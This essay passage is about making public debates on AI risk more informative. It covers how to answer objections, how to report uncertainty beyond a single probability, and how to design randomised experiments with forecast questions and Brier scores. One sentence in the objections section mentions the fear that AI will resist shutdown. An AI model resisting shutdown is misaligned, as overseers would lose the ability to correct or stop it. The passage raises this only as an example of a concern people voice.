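A writer with no opponent still has to decide how to handle objections. Mike Allen in 1991 and Daniel O'Keefe in 1999 each pooled many experiments that compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones. Both found that two-sided messages tended to be more persuasive than one-sided ones if they refuted the objections they raised, and less persuasive if they left them unanswered, although O'Keefe did not find the latter effect in advertising.

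In an AI Impacts poll, unanswered counterarguments were associated with lower estimates of AI risk. One commenter on the results suggested following each counterargument with a response. In the first of Schmid and colleagues' experiments, an opponent's claims damaged viewers' attitudes to a vaccine less when an advocate replied than when advocates stayed silent.

These results are about persuasion, and a false message can answer objections too. A writer who answers objections chooses which ones to raise and always has the last word, so an article can look balanced while favouring the writer's view. For example, a sceptic might mention the fear that AI will resist shutdown and end with the reply that today's systems are easy to switch off. A worried writer might mention that language models learn human values from human writing, but finish by saying that understanding a value is different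 from sharing it.

The objection should come from somebody who believes it, as Mill wanted, and that person should be able to respond to the answer. A newspaper could do this with little extra work by asking one expert for the best objection to another's argument, printing the other expert's reply, and then asking the first whether the reply works. Readers who see only "other experts disagree" learn that the experts are divided, which is useful, but have no way to judge who is right.

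### One number or several

Discussions of AI risk usually end up at a single probability of catastrophe, and several researchers think this is a mistake. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking AI researchers for such a number treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. People who first saw example odds for other rare events gave much lower estimates.

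Lohn proposes reporting two further quantities. Belief, in the technical sense, is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, your Belief that the next roll will be a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden sides might also have stars. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures your ignorance, and it would close as you saw the other sides.

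For AI, an expert would divide 100% between evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. Lohn shows that the sceptical and concerned forecasters who argued for eight weeks could, in principle, have had the same Belief:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

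If these were their real views, they would disagree only about the evidence for safety and about how much they don't know, so arguing about how AI might kill everyone would be a waste of time. But nobody asked them whether these were their views, and Lohn thinks the reasons they gave imply that their Beliefs did differ.

Lohn calculates the implied probability of catastrophe by dividing the evidence for it by the total evidence for and against. Awkwardly, an expert with 1% evidence for catastrophe, none against and 99% ignorance would then have to call catastrophe certain. The results also depend heavily on how analysts treat ignorance. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and the remainder is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the remainder is evidence against catastrophe, their combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the method.

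Belief and Plausibility are also harder to check than probabilities, which anyone can score once the outcome is known. Lohn says accuracy is not the main reason to use Belief and Plausibility. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A moderator could put both questions to every speaker in a few minutes, without the mathematics.

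Dropping numbers would probably make debate and reporting less accurate, because "a serious risk" can mean 1% to one listener and 50% to another. Saying what a number depends on helps more. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of the deadlier kind of catastrophe it asked about happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. A reader who sees both figures learns that these experts think much of the risk depends on the pace of progress, and can adjust their own estimate as evidence about that pace comes in.

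Some critics would prefer less talk of extinction in any form. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven calls vague extinction scenarios a smokescreen that distracts from more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replies that it is worth finding out whether researchers are concerned, and that their different worries together justify caution. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support Grace on individual readers, since headlines about existential risk did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. But newspapers have limited space, so coverage of one risk can displace coverage of another, and the experiments did not test how editors or legislators divide their attention.

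### What audiences already believe

Most people already have a view on AI risk. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. The national poll is more than three years old, and agreement doesn't show how likely people think extinction is, since someone could reasonably call a 1% risk a global priority.

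Before reading an argument, the Americans in AI Impacts' poll gave a median estimate of 11% for the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or severe loss of power, about twice the median AI researcher's estimate. The public seems less worried than specialists about smaller disasters. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median member of the public said 35%, the median expert 62% and the median superforecaster 70%.

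If expert opinion is the standard, the public may be too worried about extinction and not worried enough about lesser disasters, though the samples and questions differ too much to be sure. If that is right, a debate that made people more worried about both, or less worried about both, would correct one error and worsen the other.

These starting views also matter if the audience votes. A motion to make AI risk a priority would probably start well ahead, which would put its supporters at a disadvantage under the usual rule.

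### A better test of a debate

Organisers could find out whether a debate makes people more accurate by recruiting volunteers and assigning them at random to the debate or to one of three other groups:

| Comparison group | What organisers could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Reads both sides' written cases | Whether the live exchange adds anything |
| Hears one side only, with half hearing each side | Whether having an opponent helps |
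| Gets nothing | How much answers change because of the news, or from answering twice |

Everyone would fill in the same questionnaire before the event, right after it, and again about six weeks later. Deliberative polls already have control groups that serve the same purpose as the last group. The reading group is the most important one to add to debate research.

The questionnaire would replace the single motion with perhaps 30 claims that will prove true or false within a year or two, and people would give each a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a good source of claims because its experts have already made forecasts to compare with. Its median expert gives a 25% chance that the US, Britain or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses for 2025, and the median expert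 expects $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The panel also forecasts progress on a METR benchmark of how long a task AI models can complete.

Both teams should agree on the list beforehand and include any cruxes they can find. They should also word the questions so that "yes" favours each side about equally often. Otherwise, an audience that just became more likely to say yes could look more accurate by luck.

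A few factual questions would show what people had learned. Some should include plausible false statements, since people who hear many claims may pick up errors along with facts. The six-week survey would show how much of any improvement lasts.

The debate would count as a success if its audience's Brier scores improved more than the reading group's and were still better six weeks later. If the two groups did equally well, organisers could save money by handing out a leaflet instead of holding a debate. Neither result would show whether the audience was right about extinction, just as the forecasters' short-range scores in the 2022 tournament did not show whether they were right about it. The test could show that one format informs people better than another, which no audience vote has shown so far.

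### How many people it would take

The usual before-and-after vote needs a surprisingly large audience. Let t be turnover, the share of people who switch sides, and d the swing, both as fractions. Each person changes the result by +1, −1 or 0, so the variance of those changes is t − d². To have an 80% chance of detecting a real swing at the 5% significance level, the swing must be about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 + 0.84). The number of matched voters needed is therefore about

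n = 7.85 × (t − d²) / d².

If 6% of the audience switches one way and 3% the other, as may have happened at the Munk Debate, then t (the total share who switch) is 0.09, d (the net shift) is 0.03, and n (the number of people who need to answer both surveys) is about 780. Only 89 of about 180 people at the Harvard talk answered both surveys. At that response rate, an organiser would need an audience of nearly 1,600.

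Higher turnover makes a swing harder to distinguish from chance:

| Turnover | Swing of 3 points | Swing of 6 points | Swing of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 780 | 190 | impossible |
| 20% | 1,740 | 430 | 150 |
| 40% | 3,480 | 860 | 310 |

These figures are for one audience with no comparison group. Organisers would need about 1,560 people in each of two groups to show that a debate moved votes 3 points more than no debate did, with 9% turnover in both. Four groups would need more than 6,000 people in total.

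A study needs considerably fewer participants if it asks for probabilities instead of votes, because it can detect changes too small to flip a vote. If the changes in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 390 people per group would be enough to detect a 3-point difference between groups in the average change.

Some problems remain however large the audience is. Everyone forecasts the same events, so if a debate persuaded its audience that AI would advance quickly and AI then did, most of their forecasts would improve together. That could reflect good judgment or a single lucky guess, and even ten thousand listeners would not help us tell which. Everyone also hears the same speakers, one of whom may perform worse than usual. A convincing test would need several debates with different speakers, on subjects whose outcomes don't all depend on how quickly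 AI advances.

### What else debates are for

Organisers could fairly object that accuracy is only one reason to hold a debate, and that the most obvious other reason is to attract attention. Reading two good articles may inform people as well as a debate does, but a newspaper can't pay people to read them, as a researcher can. If a thousand people would watch the debate and fifty would read the articles, the debate could teach each person a tenth as much and still do more good in total. This argument works only if the debate makes people more accurate, because a misleading debate does more harm when more people watch it.

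Debates can also make decisions more legitimate. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that a few powerful voices dominate public discussion of AI, which may discourage others from taking part. People who lose an argument over AI policy may accept the result more readily if they saw someone make their case well. A Brier score wouldn't measure this benefit, because it doesn't depend on forecasts improving.

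Holding speakers accountable for their predictions would better serve accuracy. We can check what Hanson and Yudkowsky expected in 2011 because they said it in front of an audience, but vague wording makes some of their predictions hard to score. A moderator could prevent this by asking each speaker to finish with probabilities for a few events by specific dates. A year later, the organisers could publish how those forecasts had fared. Speakers who expected this might also make more careful claims.

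Researchers could run the experiment online rather than in the theatre. Organisers would stage the debate as usual, with a grand motion and a winner, and ask the audience only to vote. Researchers could then show the recording to randomly assigned volunteers, who would answer the longer questionnaire. This would address the hardest objection, that few people would buy a ticket for an evening on FBI loss statistics and METR benchmarks because it sounds dull beside a debate on whether AI will kill us all. A long questionnaire would also put off some of the people who did come. The online volunteers would miss the laughter and applause, so their results might not match the effect on the people in the room. For most large debates, though, far more people watch the recording than attend.
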